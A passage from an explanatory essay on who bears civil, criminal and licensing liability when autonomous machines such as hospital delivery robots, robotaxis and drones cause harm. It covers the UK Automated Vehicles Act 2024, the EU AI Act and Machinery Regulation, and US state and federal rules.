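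The British insurer scheme doesn't cover hospital robots, but a legislature could extend it to them. The patient would then only have to prove that the robot hit her while it was running itself. The hospital's insurer would pay her €3,000 and could try to recover the money from the maker, but it probably wouldn't, because an expert report on the sensors might cost more than that.

The insurer might also argue in its defence that the robots were not running themselves, because the operator's job description is to "ensure the safe running of the fleet", which implies that they need monitoring. This vague wording exposes the operator to blame and could also defeat the patient's claim.

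| | What the patient must prove | Who pays her | Effect on the operator | Pressure on the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone was careless | The hospital, as employer | Lawyers search the shift for a lapse | Weak if a hospital employee was also careless |
| Strict product liability | A defect caused the injury | The maker | Matters mainly when maker and hospital divide the cost | Strong |
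| Insurer liability | The robot caused the injury while running itself | The hospital's insurer | Usually only a witness | Depends on whether the insurer recovers its money |

Making the insurer liable is best for both the patient and the operator, at least for small injuries. But a maker whose robots cause many small injuries, like bruised feet, may never pay for any of them. Insurers can correct this by pooling similar claims or by raising premiums until hospitals choose a safer robot. If they don't, regulators have to press makers to improve their robots.

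### Who can be punished

Under criminal law, London's safety drivers count as drivers. If a safety driver is watching a television show when the car kills someone, prosecutors can charge the safety driver, as they did in Tempe, Arizona.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will limit the criminal liability of people in cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and could take control but isn't controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. This protection continues for a while after they take over. If the car has already caused the danger, they are guilty only if they then drive less well than a careful and competent driver would.

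The immunity ends if the car prompts the person to take over and they don't do so in time. The authorisation rules must make that period long enough for someone to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that period, and must respond safely if the person never takes over. If it fails to respond safely and an offence results, the person keeps the immunity. These rules are close to the principle that a duty must be achievable, because a maker can't make the person criminally liable by handing over the car a moment before a crash.

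The immunity Parliament gave to a user-in-charge doesn't cover remote operators, because a user-in-charge has to be inside the vehicle. A remote assistant who only gives advice is probably not driving and so has little need of it. But an employee who steers a car from a control room may be charged as a driver, despite seeing the road through a camera, with a delay, and so less well than a person in the car would.

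The 2024 Act makes companies responsible for the car's own behaviour. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping it safe and lawful. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a human were in control. The government can then order the entity to correct the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty, unless another company, licensed to oversee the journey, was wholly to blame.

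Individuals can still go to prison under the 2024 Act. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight commits an offence, and so does a user-in-charge who lets a car drive itself when it is obviously in a dangerous state. The maximum sentence for either offence is life imprisonment if someone dies as a result.

The 2024 Act also punishes people who mislead the regulator. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, commits a crime unless it took all reasonable precautions. The individual it nominated to be responsible for the information is also guilty, unless they prove the same defence. A senior manager who consented to the offence is guilty too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone who destroys such information to keep it from the regulator faces the same maximum, which rises to 14 years if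 this hid a heightened risk of some kind of incident and a car then killed or seriously injured someone in an incident of that kind.

If a company knows that its software ignores people who cross the road away from a crossing, its managers could go to prison for concealing this. These offences would not apply if they disclosed the fault and the regulator approved the cars anyway. This is defensible because it gives engineers a strong reason to report faults, but much then depends on whether the regulator understands the reports.

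Operators also have duties to the regulator under the 2024 Act. The regulator can require a company to produce an employee for questioning, even one who works abroad and has no other connection with Britain. A named operator who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. Prosecutors generally can't use the operator's answers against them, except in cases about lying, withholding information or obstructing an investigation. A hospital committee could sensibly do the same in its disciplinary hearings, requiring operators to answer but generally not using their answers against them.

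The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. New regulations will reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles from 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). These rules protect supervisors, because a driver misled by an advertisement is less likely to watch the road.

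#### Penalties away from the road

In a British hospital, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 would matter more than any of these rules. An employer must protect staff, patients and visitors so far as is reasonably practicable. If prosecutors show that the hospital exposed patients to a risk, the hospital has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The logistics manager's unread or ignored warnings would make that difficult. Employees must take reasonable care too, so an operator who deliberately sent a robot through a crowd could also be charged. The operator who was busy at the lift is unlikely to be charged.

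The European Union's AI Act adds duties specific to supervision. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent, trained people with authority and to give them the "necessary support". A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provider or deployer pays the fine, not the employee who oversaw the system.

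Together, the two articles cover information, competence and authority, but neither mentions time, the fourth condition for a real supervisory role. A regulator could treat enough time as part of the required support, but a hospital could train its operator well, install a stop button and still assign that person 30 robots.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A delivery robot may not count as high-risk.

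### Who can lose the licence to operate

A fine may cost a large company less than a day's income, but the company can't carry passengers without a licence. Licensing also suits robot fleets because a software fault in one machine is probably present in all of them.

Britain's 2024 Act divides this permission between two roles, though one company may fill both. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the vehicle. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a "licensed no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee the journey. Here "operator" means a company, so it corresponds to the deployer, not the person at the screen. The company has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

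It makes sense to place this duty on the company. If a car waits ten minutes for help, the regulator can ask whether the company employed enough assistants, and doesn't need to decide whether a particular one was slow. The regulator can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, although the company may appeal on the ground that the decision was unreasonable.

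Little of the scheme is operating yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that new rules against tampering with self-driving software began on 1 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, but without the civil penalties for breaking a permit's conditions. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the main scheme until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft in June. Anthony Gold Solicitors expect the full regulations in late 2027.

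A passenger permit in London needs the consent of Transport for London, which has six weeks to refuse with written reasons. If it does not reply, the law treats it as having consented. Waymo told the news agency AFP that it hopes to carry passengers in London with nobody behind the wheel by the end of 2026, The Straits Times reported.

#### California and Texas

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, compares the notice to a ticket, but it leads to a review by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles instead of an automatic fine. The department can limit where and how fast a fleet drives, or suspend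 or revoke the company's permit.

The department has used such powers before. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which General Motors owned, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The following year, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, an effect that few fines would have had.

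California's new rules also set training standards for remote staff and require a way for emergency services to speak to them. Companies must be able to move vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes of an instruction. That is easy if software can redirect the cars, but harder if a power cut has left them stuck, as happened to Waymo cars in San Francisco in 2025. If 20 cars are stuck in the area and each needs an assistant for one minute, the company needs ten assistants working at once to meet the limit. The rule puts this duty on the company, which can hire enough assistants, and not on the individual assistants.

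Texas long had lighter rules, but Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation before running commercial vehicles without drivers, and lets the state suspend or revoke that authorisation. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations also require emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked ambulances and other first responders.

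Congress has so far left liability to the states. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require makers to submit a safety case and would override state bans on their vehicles. According to the National Law Review, the bill would neither create new liability rules nor protect makers from lawsuits, and it passed its subcommittee 12 to 11. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses more on limiting where the vehicles may drive. In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). None of these proposals would settle how many vehicles one person may supervise.

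#### From the pilot to the company

Drone law is also shifting duties from a person to an organisation. Under the standard American rules for small drones, a certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight, must keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time. A company needs a waiver or other special approval to operate differently.

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The company flying the drones would hold the permit or certificate and answer for the safety of its flights. It would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. A delivery company with the simpler permit could have up to 100 drones in operation.

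This would move most legal duties from the pilot to the company, which decides how many drones to fly and how many people to employ. But a supervisor with "overall responsibility" could still become the person everyone blames. That depends on whether the supervisor can refuse to launch more drones than the coordinators can handle.

#### Permission to sell instead of permission to run

European law controls machines such as delivery robots mainly by restricting what their makers may sell. A hospital, for example, needs no licence to run them. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a "supervisory function". This function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them to dangerous situations that need their intervention. The supervisor may use it only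 to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not work unless the function is active.

This regulation applies to the bruised foot more directly than the others. A robot that can't detect a footrest also can't alert anyone to it, so the patient could argue that the maker had failed to meet the requirement. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

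But the regulation applies to each machine separately. Even if each of the hospital's 12 robots gave a supervisor a perfect view, one person could not watch all 12 views at once. The maker would have complied with the law, and the hospital would still decide how many robots to assign to each operator.
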